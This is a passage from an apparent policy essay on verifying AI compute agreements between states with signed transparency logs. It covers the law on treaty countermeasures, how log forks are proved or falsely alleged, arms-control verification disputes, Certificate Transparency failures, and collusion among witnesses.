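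Before it stops signing, B must call on A to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate. It may skip the announcement and the offer only for urgent measures needed to preserve its rights. Secretly withholding signatures would therefore usually be unlawful, even if B had a genuine complaint. When the United States withheld New START data in 2023, it gave Russia notice and offered to reverse the step. B must also suspend a countermeasure if A's wrongful act has ended and the dispute is before a tribunal that can bind both states.

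The response must be proportionate to the injury. *State responsibility* discusses an arbitration over air services in which France had stopped an American airline from changing to a different size of aircraft in London on its route from the US west coast. The United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal did not find this clearly disproportionate, even though it cost the French carriers more. However, when Czechoslovakia diverted the Danube after Hungary unlawfully abandoned a joint dam project, the International Court of Justice held that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

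Whether B's withholding of signatures is a proportionate response to a breach depends partly on what the agreement says happens by default when a signature is missing. Withholding them is a mild response if A's unsigned checkpoints still count, but it might be out of proportion to a minor breach if A then loses access to imported chips.

A countermeasure should also be reversible as far as possible. B can sign a later checkpoint but cannot recreate the precise dates A lost in the meantime. The Commission recognises that some effects are permanent. It gives the example of a duty to notify others of an activity, which has no value once the activity is over.

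Third countries may create a larger problem for B. A countermeasure excuses a breach only towards the state that committed the original wrong. If the agreement obliges B to sign A's checkpoints for the benefit of every member, withholding a signature may also breach B's duty to another member, C, which has done nothing wrong. If the agreement were only between A and B, C would have no such claim, even if it relied on B's signatures. B would therefore find it much harder to lawfully suspend a multilateral duty to sign.

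The legal position changes if A violates the AI agreement itself. The Commission gives disarmament treaties as an example of agreements in which each member's performance depends on everyone else's. If a breach of such an agreement radically affects the position of all the other members, each of them counts as injured and may take countermeasures. A secret training run far above the agreed limit might qualify, but one late checkpoint probably would not.

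The drafters could bar states from withholding a signature as a countermeasure, since a treaty may replace the general rules on countermeasures with its own. The treaties of the European Union do this by providing their own system of enforcement. The drafters should also address the right, under the law of treaties, to suspend an agreement after a material breach. Otherwise B could accuse A of a material breach and claim that B's duty to sign was suspended along with the rest of the agreement.

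## Which fork accusations can be proved and which cannot

If B wants to suspend its duties because A has forked its log, B must first convince other states that the fork exists. Sometimes two short messages signed by A are enough. In other cases B has only its word, and other states must decide whether to believe it.

The log of four entries with root R4 is large enough to show the difference. Suppose A adds entries 5 and 6 in the version it shows B, but 5′ and 6′ in the version it shows C. If H(x, y) is the hash of two strings together, the roots are:

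```
Five entries, B's version    R5  = H(R4, h5)
Six entries, B's version     R6  = H(R4, H(h5, h6))
Six entries, C's version     R6′ = H(R4, H(h5′, h6′))
```

### Two signed checkpoints of the same size

If B and C each hold a checkpoint that A signed for six entries, but B's has root R6 and C's has root R6′, the pair proves the fork to anyone who has A's public key, because an append-only log has only one root at each size. Nobody needs to see the entries, trust B or C, or know when either received its copy. Checkpoints that differ only in the optional extension lines that *Transparency Log Checkpoints* allows are not a fork, because the same size and root commit A to the same entries.

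B and C have to compare their copies. Haeberlen and colleagues describe a server with ten units of storage to lend that grants eight to one client and five to another. Each signed answer looks valid on its own, so the clients can prove the misconduct only by putting the two together. The proof never expires, because others can still check it after the server deletes its old log entries.

### Two signed checkpoints of different sizes

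If B holds only R5 and C holds only R6′, the two signatures do not yet prove a fork, because an honest log would also have different roots at five and six entries.

B and C can prove the fork by showing that the trees have different fifth entries. Hashing R4 with h5 gives R5, so h5 is the fifth entry's hash in B's version. Hashing h5′ with h6′, and then R4 with the result, gives R6′, so h5′ is the fifth entry's hash in C's version. The four hashes R4, h5, h5′ and h6′, 128 bytes in all, are conclusive and reveal nothing about what the entries contain.

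However, B and C may not have all four. When the log grew from four entries to five, B's witness received h5 as the consistency proof. C's witness went straight from four to six and received only the combined hash H(h5′, h6′), so it cannot recover h5′. Only A can supply the missing hash, unless an auditor has examined entry 5′ and kept the proof that came with it. Auditors should therefore keep those proofs, even for entries that looked harmless.

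Otherwise, C can ask A for a consistency proof between the two checkpoints. If the log had only grown, A could answer with h5, h6 and R4, from which anyone could rebuild both roots. After a fork, A can't find any hashes that work. PeerReview uses the same kind of challenge, in which two signed statements from a computer's log convince everyone that an honest computer could produce the entries connecting them.

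If A doesn't answer, PeerReview treats A as suspected, not exposed. Under an agreement with a public board and a deadline, A's silence would breach its duty to answer but would not prove a fork, because a fire could have destroyed A's records. The penalty for silence should still be close to the penalty for a fork; otherwise, an owner that had forked its log would stay silent. This is not too harsh on honest owners, because they need to keep only the hashes, which take up about 32 megabytes for a million entries, and can store copies in several cities.

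In PeerReview, suspicion can lapse once a computer deletes its old entries, typically after some months. An AI agreement should instead require owners to keep the hashes for as long as the agreement lasts.

### A checkpoint that A did not sign

Anyone can write down A's log name, a number and a random string, so an unsigned checkpoint is no evidence against A. B's cosignature doesn't change this, because it adds only B's word that A's signature was once there. In PeerReview, a computer discards any message without a valid signature. B should likewise discard an unsigned root from A's diplomats, because B could never use it to prove anything.

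### Four false accusations

B could also accuse A unfairly, and its chances of success depend on what it can get hold of.

| B's accusation | What B needs | A's defence | What may stay undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signed two conflicting checkpoints (B forged one with A's stolen key) | A's private key | A prompt report of the theft, and the cosignatures on the genuine checkpoint | Whether A or a thief signed the other one |
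| A showed B a different root, without a signature | Nothing | B has no evidence | What A showed B |
| A's consistency proof failed | Nothing | Publish the proof | Whether the first copy was faulty or B altered it |
| A forked its log to deceive (the fork was an accident) | Two genuine checkpoints | Open the entries on both branches | What A intended |

If State A posts a valid proof on the public board, it completely refutes the claim that its log fails the consistency check, even if nobody ever learns what happened to the first copy of the proof.

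The claim about an unsigned root should fail for lack of evidence, though newspapers may report it anyway.

### When B has stolen A's key

A forged checkpoint is far more dangerous, because its signature passes every test. PeerReview guarantees that honest computers never expose one another, but it assumes that nobody can forge an honest computer's signature.

Suppose B's spies copy A's key. B knows R4 from its work as a witness, so it can invent two entries, compute a new root and sign a checkpoint for six entries. It can send the forgery to E, an honest witness that last signed at four entries. The consistency proof is valid, so E cosigns. When A submits its genuine six-entry checkpoint, E refuses because it has already signed a different root for that size. E now holds two conflicting checkpoints with A's signature and may accuse A in good faith.

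This attack at least alerts A, which can report the theft within the hour. B could instead keep the forgery for months and then say that a defector supplied it. The forgery would then have no cosignatures, except perhaps B's own, and A's genuine checkpoint would have been in the public record since the day it was due.

Neither fact proves A innocent. If A had really shown a second version privately to one country, that version might also lack cosignatures, and A could still blame a thief when it came to light. C would see the same two signatures and hear the same excuse in either case. Simmons's host could similarly dismiss a genuine seismic reading as a forgery by the monitor.

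No deadline for reporting a stolen key protects against both forged forks and false denials of real ones. If an agreement held A responsible for everything its key signs until it reports a theft, B could put A in breach by stealing the key and publishing a forgery before A noticed. If A instead had a day after publication to report a theft, it could disown any real fork by claiming that its key was stolen on the day someone exposed the fork.

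The drafters can make both key theft and false reports of theft less likely by requiring two signatures on each checkpoint, from keys that A stores in separate places. A thief would have to steal both keys, and A would have to claim that it had lost both. A theft report should also have consequences for A, such as letting auditors examine every entry added since the last undisputed checkpoint. But the consequences must not be too severe, because B might steal the keys just to force A to open its records.

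### When the fork was an accident

A's server might crash after signing R6 and restart from a backup that contains only four entries. It would then log the next two events as entries 5′ and 6′ and sign R6′. Public certificate logs have also forked by accident. B could publish both checkpoints and truthfully say that A signed them, while implying that A meant to deceive.

A's best defence is to open the disputed entries. If all four describe ordinary work and match the data centre's sensor readings, the fork was probably harmless. If entries 5 and 6 record a training run and entries 5′ and 6′ record chatbot traffic on the same chips during the same hours, a crash doesn't explain the difference. Reporting the fork before anyone else finds it also helps A, although a government could stage a crash to excuse a deliberate fork and then report it promptly.

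*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* discusses this problem for mismatched hashes in general, which could result from cheating, a memory error caused by a cosmic ray, or faulty software. If a cheater can pass off a mismatch as a malfunction, deterrence weakens, but if every bug counts as a violation, the agreement soon collapses. The draft therefore proposes that the two sides agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that reliably attributes the mismatch to error or malice. That may not be possible for a fork, because investigators can establish what both branches contain and still not know why A signed them.

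### How B's earlier signature can contradict its later story

Suppose B accuses A on 20 May, after signing these checkpoints from A:

| Date | What B cosigned |
|---|---|
| 1 May, noon | Four entries, root R4 |
| 2 May, noon | Six entries, root R6 |
| 9 May, noon | Seven entries, extending R6 |

B might say that A's log had only four entries on 3 May and that A inserted the other two later. A can refute this with B's signature on R6, dated 2 May. B might say instead that the six-entry root it accepted on 2 May was R6′. B's signature on R6 contradicts that too, and if B produces a cosigned copy of R6′ as support, it proves that it has double-signed.

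B might also say that A sent it R6′ on 3 May and that B's witness refused to sign. This third story is harder to refute because it is compatible with all three cosignatures. But it is less believable because B signed again on 9 May without mentioning a fork. An agreement could strengthen A's defence by requiring a witness to publish evidence of a fork within, say, two days of finding it.

The defence fails completely if B says that A showed R6′ privately to a fourth country, D. B's signatures are not evidence of what A showed D. Even signatures from ten other witnesses would not rule out a private version, because A could have shown it to D alone. If D has a copy with A's signature, A must explain it as a theft or an accident, but an unsigned copy is not enough evidence to require a response from A.

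B could also disown its receipts by claiming someone had stolen its witness key. The agreement should therefore hold witnesses to the same rules on reporting stolen keys as log owners.

### The 150-kiloton dispute

Past arms control accusations often rested on measurements that the two sides interpreted differently. For example, the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union between 1981 and 1990 of "likely" violations of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) attributes the accusations to US overestimates of the size of Soviet explosions.

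The treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the Hiroshima bomb. It remained unratified until 1990, but both countries said they were observing it. American analysts estimated the size of each Soviet test, its yield, from seismic stations outside the Soviet Union. They measured the strength of the waves and applied a formula:

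```
magnitude = a + b × log(yield) + bias correction
```

The constants a and b came from explosions of known yield, mainly American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock deep beneath both sites weakens seismic waves. An explosion of the same size produces a stronger signal at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, where the rock doesn't weaken the waves in this way. Without a large enough bias correction, the formula therefore overestimates the size of Soviet explosions. American scientists had known about the problem since the mid-1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

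After the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force centre that monitored Soviet tests reported several well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed correcting. To be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests, it recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested. This made legal tests near the limit more likely to look like violations.

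The estimates also had a random error, which officials called a "factor of two". For a test at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, 95% of the estimates should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and about half would be above the limit even if the bias correction were perfect. In 1987 a Defense Department witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300, and described violations of that size as militarily important. But a government that wanted to cheat could not choose the error, and a 300-kiloton test had less than 1 chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below and was just as likely to measure above 600.

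In June 1988 the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency repeated the charge to Congress. When members asked for his reasoning, he came close to treating uncertainty as evidence of guilt. He said the United States considered violations likely because it could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt.

With the best estimate of the bias, a few Soviet tests still measured above 150 kilotons, but by no more than random error would produce if every test had been legal. Further support came in 1989, when a Soviet journal published the yields of many past explosions. A Norwegian station had recorded a different type of seismic wave from four of them, and its readings matched the published yields to within 30%. In February 1990 the US government dropped the word "likely" and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit.

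The Reagan administration preferred to measure yields with CORRTEX, a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. In 1988 Soviet scientists went to Nevada to watch a demonstration, and CORRTEX measured the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The State Department insisted that the test complied. The Soviet news agency TASS agreed, reporting that distant Soviet stations had measured 140 kilotons using seismic readings, a method Washington had dismissed as unreliable.

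Van der Vink and Paine also argue that American officials exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete ban on testing. Their claim is partly a judgement about motives, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an advocacy group that had helped set up seismic stations near the Soviet site. The evidence that the formula was biased is stronger, because the Air Force's own panel accepted that it needed correcting.

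Exchanging data earlier might have prevented much of the dispute. The treaty's original protocol required each side to reveal the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct test area, which would have let the other side calibrate its formula. But the exchange depended on ratification and did not happen until June 1988.

A consistency proof needs no such calibration, because the hash function gives the same output in every country. Software can still have bugs, so before the agreement takes effect, A and B should exchange sample logs with valid and invalid proofs and confirm that their programs agree on every one. The documents submitted with the test treaty also excused one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year. An AI agreement could similarly excuse an occasional accidental fork if the owner reports it promptly and opens both branches.

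### A tremor near Novaya Zemlya

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations detected a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. CIA analysts first told senior officials that it was a nuclear explosion, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. A Pentagon official publicly described a seismic event "with explosive characteristics" near the test site, as Kudrik (1997) reported for the environmental group Bellona. Russia denied the charge and demanded an apology.

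The United States already had evidence against a nuclear test. About an hour after the tremor, computers at an international monitoring centre in Virginia placed it at sea, more than 60 miles from Novaya Zemlya, according to *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*, a newspaper report from that October. A more thorough analysis two days later gave the same result. Yet the US government took more than two months to rule out a nuclear test, according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997).

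In November the CIA announced that the event was not nuclear and was almost certainly unrelated to the test site. Experts still could not say whether it was an earthquake or a conventional explosion. The suspicion had some basis, because Russia probably did carry out weapons-related experiments at the site in the same month as the event. But analysts had connected two unrelated events. An accuser could make a similar mistake by comparing checkpoints from two different logs kept by A. If the accuser had to publish both checkpoints with the charge, other states would notice the mistake quickly, because each checkpoint contains the log's name.

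### The 2026 accusation against China

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. His speech, contained in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), alleged that China had used decoupling to hide its tests but included no seismic data. According to Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026), China called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

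The CTBTO, which runs the test-ban treaty's monitoring network, replied the same day that its stations had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time (CTBTO, 2026). On 17 February an American official added that the event had a magnitude of 2.75 and occurred at 9:18 GMT. The CTBTO then reported that its network had detected two very small events at 9:18, twelve seconds apart. The network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Both events were far below that level, so the CTBTO could not confidently determine their cause from this data alone.

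China could not use the lack of a clear detection to prove its innocence. Liang cites a 2012 US National Academies estimate that decoupling in rock reduces the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 400-ton test could therefore look like one of 10 to 20 tons, well below the network's threshold. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal that could fit an explosion, but its head of seismology said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that the signal was weak and recorded at only one station. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge. Satellite images did not settle the question either, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

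Later in February the American official called the event "a probable explosion", based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes, according to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*. This was more cautious than DiNanno's flat statement that China had conducted a test. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) reported that the dispute continued into September, when the United States was holding quiet talks with China amid doubts about Chinese compliance.

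The test-ban treaty provides ways to investigate disputed claims, including on-site inspections, but states cannot use them until the treaty enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications. An AI agreement could have the same gap if states began cosigning checkpoints before agreeing on who may open the entries in a disputed fork. Rivals could then prove that a log had forked but would have no way to find out what its owner was hiding.

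## How often logs fork by accident

How suspicious a fork looks depends partly on how often honest operators cause one by accident. The longest record of such accidents comes from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of website certificates. Browsers such as Chrome decide which of these logs to recognise, and outside monitors check them continually.

Andrew Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counted 23 failures from 2016 to 2025. Sixteen were fatal to the log, including four cases of inconsistent checkpoints and one compromise of a private key. He traces the 23 failures to these causes:

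| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The log accepted entries before writing them into the tree | 10, of which 4 are his best guess |
| Unsuitable storage, mainly databases that are hard to restore | 6 |
| Configuration mistakes | 2 |
| Cosmic rays | 2 |
| Manual administration, too few resources, a security breach | 1 each |

These forks began with mundane errors, not deliberate deception. In 2016 the operator of the Izenpe log used the same key for a test log and the real one (Sleevi, 2016, *Upcoming CT Log Removal*). In 2020 TrustAsia connected a test log to the live system's database, and two of its logs forked.

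The most common cause, which would also matter in an AI agreement, is that a log accepts a record to write later, then writes it too late or loses it. If that record were a sensor's report of a training run, its absence would look like concealment.

### A rough rate

A table kept by SSLMate, Ayer's monitoring company, lists about 160 logs that Chrome has recognised at some time. Four forks in 160 logs is about 1 in 40, and 16 fatal failures is 1 in 10. However, operators usually start a new log for each year or half-year of certificates, so many of the 160 continue an earlier log from the same service.

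*A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)* (2024) found 10 active logs run by five companies in June 2024, apparently counting all volumes of a service as one log. If about ten services ran throughout the decade, another estimate of the fork rate is four in 100 service-years, or one every 25 years for each service. At that rate, an AI agreement with twenty logs would see an accidental fork about every 15 months. Four events are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could easily be half or double this one.

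AI activity logs might fork by accident less often than certificate logs, since some certificate logs have accepted more than two billion entries. But they might also fork more often, because secrecy would make it harder for operators to learn from one another's mistakes.

### Venafi's two minutes

The best-documented fork happened to Venafi, which ran its certificate log on Amazon's cloud and backed it up to Amazon's storage service. The storage service failed on 28 February 2017.

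| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:36 | Venafi makes its last successful backup |
| 17:38 | Backups start to fail, while the log keeps growing |
| 18:42 | The log issues a checkpoint for 90,167 entries |
| 18:55 | Amazon's software automatically shuts down the server |
| 22:22 | A replacement server loads the old backup and signs a checkpoint for 90,161 entries |
| 22:23 | The faulty checkpoint becomes public |
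| 22:25 | Venafi notices and stops the server |
| 22:32 | The log issues a correct checkpoint, again for 90,167 entries |

The log forked because four entries were in different places in the two versions. For instance, the certificate at position 90,157 in the faulty version was at position 90,160 in the correct one. Losing the last six entries would not have forked the log on its own, because the longer version would still have extended the shorter one.

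The faulty checkpoint reached nine monitors. One belonged to Ayer, who published both checkpoints and the log's failed consistency proof in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (2017). Google's two monitors missed the fork because they happened to check before and after it. SSLMate now polls each log every five minutes, which gives it a 40% chance of catching a two-minute fork. Other brief forks may have escaped notice, so Ayer's count is best read as a minimum.

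### Should an innocent fork end a log?

Venafi gave a detailed account of the outage and listed the six missing certificates, all of which were in the correct version. In the discussion Ayer had started, Ben Laurie of Google argued that Chrome should keep the log if Venafi could show that nothing was lost, because the log would then meet "the intent of the system, if not the letter". He said that no operator can run a perfectly reliable log, that disqualification is very expensive for the operator, and that monitors could add an instruction to ignore one checkpoint.

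Ryan Sleevi, who announced Chrome's decisions on logs, disagreed. He worried that Venafi might have promised to include another certificate around the time of the fork and then left it out. Laurie correctly replied that any log can break such a promise, with or without a fork. But Sleevi also objected to making everyone who writes monitoring software handle exceptions at short notice.

Ayer's objection was more practical: after a fork, a program can no longer check that the log has only grown, which is the main attraction of these logs. Monitors that had accepted the faulty version were rejecting every new entry because the hashes no longer matched. Less careful monitors had carried on from the wrong position and skipped some certificates without noticing. To recover, a monitor would have to go back to a checkpoint from before the fork, and some kept no old checkpoints. The stray checkpoint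 would also keep setting off alarms wherever it turned up. Ayer wrote that Venafi might be honest, but nobody could distinguish its actions from those of a malicious log.

On 13 March, because of a faulty backup, Venafi's server started with an empty database and signed a checkpoint for zero entries. Every log extends an empty one, so this was not strictly a fork, but it did not help Venafi's case. The next day, Sleevi announced in *Upcoming Log Removal* (2017) that Chrome would drop the log from 28 March. He praised Venafi's openness and said that the decision affected fewer than 2,000 certificates.

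Google Chrome's stated policy is now to retire a log after a serious violation, whether accidental or intentional, because Chrome cannot tell the two apart.

### One wrong bit in Yeti 2022

An even smaller error ended Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate company DigiCert. On 30 June 2021 the root that Ayer's monitor calculated from the log's first 65,569,149 entries didn't match the root in the signed checkpoint. He traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066. In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, Ayer (2021) recounts that he computed the correct hash of that entry and flipped each bit of the hash in turn. With one bit flipped, the hash fitted the tree. A hardware fault or a cosmic ray had probably changed the bit before the log signed the checkpoint.

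DigiCert could not repair the log. To do so, it would have had to either find a certificate that produced the faulty hash, which is computationally infeasible, or sign a second root for the same tree size, which would have been a fork.

A rival's witness would have cosigned Yeti's checkpoint, because witnesses see only hashes and the faulty hash was part of a consistent tree. In an AI agreement, an auditor who opened the entry would find that it did not match its logged hash. B could then accuse A of replacing the original record.

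A would have an unusually good defence, though. No computer could make the roughly 2^248 attempts A would need to find a different record whose hash is within one bit of the committed one. A one-bit difference is therefore almost conclusive evidence that the record is the original. Browsers have no procedure for accepting such evidence, but an agreement could provide one.

### What a hostile witness would have kept

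Suppose Venafi's log had been A's activity log, and B's witness had cosigned the checkpoint for 90,167 entries at 18:42. At 22:23 the replacement server submits its checkpoint for 90,161 entries. It gives an old size of 90,155, taken from the backup, and B's witness refuses because it has 90,167 on record. If the server retries with an old size of 90,167, the witness refuses again because a log cannot shrink.

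The refusal helps A by alerting its engineers within seconds. But the faulty checkpoint carries A's valid signature, and B may keep it to use in a later dispute.

The timing would be harder to prove than it was for Venafi. Certificate logs date their checkpoints, but the basic format in *Transparency Log Checkpoints* has no date. B could claim that A sent the faulty version last week, and A could not refute this from the checkpoint alone. A would be safest publishing the mistake on the day it happened.

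A witness that had last signed at 90,155 entries would accept the faulty checkpoint and then refuse the correct one. A's accident would leave two honest witnesses on different branches of a fork, each with a reason to suspect A.

### Catching the mistake at home

The simplest safeguard is a domestic witness, a separate machine in A's country that verifies every checkpoint before it goes abroad. It would give B no assurance, since A controls it, but it would have stopped Venafi from releasing its faulty checkpoint. The witness must not share storage or backups with the log, or the same failed restoration could reset both.

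A better version would check before signing. The device that holds A's key could store the last size and root it signed, and sign only what extends them. A spy would then have no signed mistake to steal. If the device loses its memory, it should stay locked until A's staff have compared it with the latest checkpoint on the public board.

To prevent errors like those at Izenpe and TrustAsia, Ayer recommends a lock like the one in Sunlight, a program for running certificate logs. The lock detects reused keys and stops two programs from writing to the same log. He also advises operators to store the new checkpoint before issuing a receipt for an entry, and to keep the data in numbered files that never change. He estimates that these measures would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. In an AI agreement, test logs, including any samples that A and B exchange beforehand, should also have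 their own names and keys.

None of this would have saved Yeti 2022, because a log with one wrong hash can still grow consistently. A could guard against such an error by having two computers hash each entry independently and compare the results before the log accepts it.

### Reporting and repairing a fork

Some accidents will still get through. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* expects operators to watch for problems, correct them promptly and keep a public mailing list informed. An AI agreement could go further and set out the repair in advance:

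1. A stops the log and, within a day of learning about the fork, posts both checkpoints on the public board.
2. A publishes proofs connecting each of them to the last checkpoint before the two versions diverged.
3. An auditor opens every entry that is missing from one version or in a different place. In Venafi's case there would have been ten, the four that moved and the six that were missing.
4. The log continues from the version that has the required cosignatures. A adds any entries found only in the other version to the end, marked as late.
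5. The board lists the stray checkpoint by its size and root, with the auditor's findings, so that other states' software can recognise it.

A witness that signed the stray version has to go back to the last shared checkpoint before it can sign the surviving one. It will then have signed both sides of a fork, which would normally prove misconduct. The witness should therefore post a signed notice before it restarts, and the agreement should excuse only the signatures that the notice covers.

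This is close to what Laurie wanted for Venafi. The objections about software matter less in a treaty, where a few dozen governments could update their programs together. Ayer's point about malicious logs is more serious here because the log owner is the suspect, so the repair depends on an auditor opening the entries rather than on A's account of the accident.

### Why retirement is the wrong remedy

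Chrome can retire a log without investigating the operator's motives because website certificates carry receipts from several logs and still work if one is lost. The burden falls mostly on the operator, who needs about 100 days to bring a replacement into service, according to *DigiCert working to address log issues* (DeBlasio, 2025).

A laboratory covered by an AI agreement might have only one log. If other states stopped accepting it for 100 days, its owner would lose credit for lawful work but would also have time for a secret training run. If forked logs were retired, A could also escape an entry it regretted committing to by forking the log on purpose, claiming it was an accident and starting again with an empty log. After a fork, A should therefore remain bound by everything it has signed on both branches.

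The rarer accidental forks are, the more reason other states have to suspect that A forked its log deliberately. Suppose accidents fork 4 logs in every 100 per year, as in the rough estimate above, and states deliberately fork 1 in 100, a figure chosen only for illustration. If others are equally likely to discover both kinds, 20% of the forks they find will be deliberate. Now suppose domestic witnesses and better software prevent nine accidents out of ten. Accidents then fork only 0.4 logs in every 100, and about 71% of the remaining forks are deliberate.

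Better safeguards thus make each remaining fork more incriminating, so an owner that has installed them needs a quick way to show that a fork was accidental. It can do this by opening the entries. Suppose both versions contain the same records in nine out of ten accidental forks but only one out of fifty deliberate ones. If the opened records match, the 71% probability that the fork was deliberate drops to about 5%.

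An agreement could therefore treat every fork, accidental or not, as a breach that obliges A to open the disputed entries, and base any heavier penalty on what the auditor finds. A refusal to open them should count heavily against A. Repeated accidents should also have consequences. After a second fork within a year, for example, A might have to let foreign engineers inspect its log software and backups.

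## How allied witnesses could collude, and what makes a witness independent

A domestic witness can catch A's accidental forks, but A can order it to sign a deliberate one. A foreign witness is no better if its government is willing to help A.

Suppose three witnesses watch A's log: B, its rival; F, its ally; and N, a neutral state. A checkpoint counts as filed once two of them have cosigned it. A sends the six-entry checkpoint with root R6 to B and the one with root R6′ to N. Each has seen only the first four entries, so neither can detect the conflict, and both sign honestly. F then signs both checkpoints. A now has two valid filings for the same log size, one signed by B and F and the other by N and F, and can show them to different audiences.

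F needs no special equipment for this. It keeps two records of the last checkpoint it signed, one for each branch, and runs the normal checks against the matching record. A post by transparency.dev on confidential computing explains that such misuse is hard to spot because users can check a log's promises against the log itself, but a witness keeps no history of the checkpoints it has signed.

F can also put a false date on its signature. If every witness that C accepts is helping A, A can discard its log, write a new one, and have them all sign it with last year's date.

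B could use allies too. If B and three friendly witnesses all say that A's request never arrived, C may well blame A, because four separate connections rarely fail together. But if B told the witnesses what to say, the four statements are no stronger evidence than B's alone. With a public board and a duty to answer requests posted there, C doesn't have to weigh these statements.

A colluding majority can do more harm if the agreement lets witnesses vote on disputes that no calculation can settle, such as whether A opened its records on time. The majority could then convict A falsely, just as a dishonest majority would defeat the complaint threshold in Vigil. But it could not fake proof of a fork, which requires a second checkpoint signed by A.

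### What collusion cannot change

If B has signed R6, or C has saved a copy of it with A's signature, A cannot later produce a consistency proof for a version with a different entry 5. Colluding witnesses would not make that easier, however many there were. But they can sign the altered log, and if the acceptance rule doesn't require B's signature, they can make it count as filed. B would still hold the evidence against the altered log, though other states might not see it until much later.

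*Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) proves that cosigning prevents split views as long as a threshold number of witnesses are honest. The proof assumes that this condition holds, but the drafters of an agreement would have to estimate how many witnesses are honest, and the number of keys is a poor guide to that.

### Fifteen devices that count as one witness

A better guide to independence is who can direct each key. All the witnesses that one government or organisation can direct count as one independent unit, however many keys or devices they have. Engineers who build transparency logs use a similar idea. *Modern Transparency Logs*, a set of slides by the cryptography engineer Valsorda, calls witnesses "reputational units" because each stakes its reputation on signing honestly.

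The ArmoredWitness network shows how far the two counts can differ. It consists of 15 small devices, each with its own key, held by custodians around the world. The hardware and software are open to inspection, and a public log records software updates. Yet transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* names a single reputational unit behind all 15, the Google team TrustFabric. The reason, according to a 2025 message on Sigsum's mailing list, is that Google selects the individuals who hold the devices and controls the software updates.

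This mattered in practice when Simon Josefsson was preparing a software release and wanted to tell users which cosignatures to require. He picked five of the devices and proposed requiring cosignatures from any three. Dahlberg (2025) suggested requiring eight of the 15. Möller replied that an attacker who controlled the log and just one device could defeat that rule. The attacker would show one version of the log to seven honest devices and another version to the other seven, then have the compromised device sign both, giving each version eight signatures.

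Möller still thought the rule was a reasonable start. He argued that the easiest way to attack the devices was probably through a software update, and that a bad update could compromise all 15 as easily as one. A stricter rule would add little protection against that attack. The extra devices do make the network more reliable, because it keeps working when several are offline. The public record of updates may also help investigators after an attack.

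Separate companies can have the same problem. Sigsum's first ready-made policy for production use relies on witnesses run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis. In *Named policies for Sigsum*, Rudberg (2026) acknowledges that their shared parent company is a weakness. Two of the companies also run the policy's two logs, so the parent could in principle direct both logs and all their witnesses.

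By the same test, a government that puts witnesses in fifteen of its embassies counts as one witness. If F's server takes its software updates from A, it belongs to A's unit, even though it is nominally F's. If F controls its own server and can refuse A's requests, F is a separate unit, but it may still agree to help A. Counting units excludes the witnesses that A can command, but it doesn't show which of the others A could persuade.

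### Shared software, suppliers and hosting

Witnesses under separate governments can also fail together without colluding, and a small risk they share can easily outweigh larger risks they face separately. As an illustration, suppose each of three witnesses has a 1% chance per year of losing its key to an intruder. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all three keys in the same year is one in a million. Now suppose all three run the same program, and there is one chance in a thousand that it has a flaw exposing every key. The joint risk is then about one in a thousand, and almost all of it comes from the program.

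Some existing witnesses share software or machines. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* describes witnesses that have a different operator from the ArmoredWitness devices but run OmniWitness, which TrustFabric developed. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a test witness that runs in the same process as the company's test logs and on the same machine as its production logs. That is reasonable for a test, but in an AI agreement an intruder on such a machine might gain access to both a log and its witness.

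Hosting can also undo geographical separation. TrustFabric's newer test witnesses accept requests in several regions but share a single regional database, according to transparency.dev. Confidential computing carries a similar risk because it relies on the chipmaker AMD and Google's cloud service to attest that the right program is running. If ten governments adopted the same arrangement, a flaw at either company could affect all ten.

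An agreement could require each state to declare who wrote its witness software, who can update it, who made the processor and who hosts the machine. Relying parties could then see which signatures might fail together. At least two teams should write witness programs independently. Two programs will probably contain more bugs than one, but each bug will affect fewer witnesses. Complete separation is unrealistic because only a few companies make suitable processors.

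### Euratom and the inspection of allies by allies

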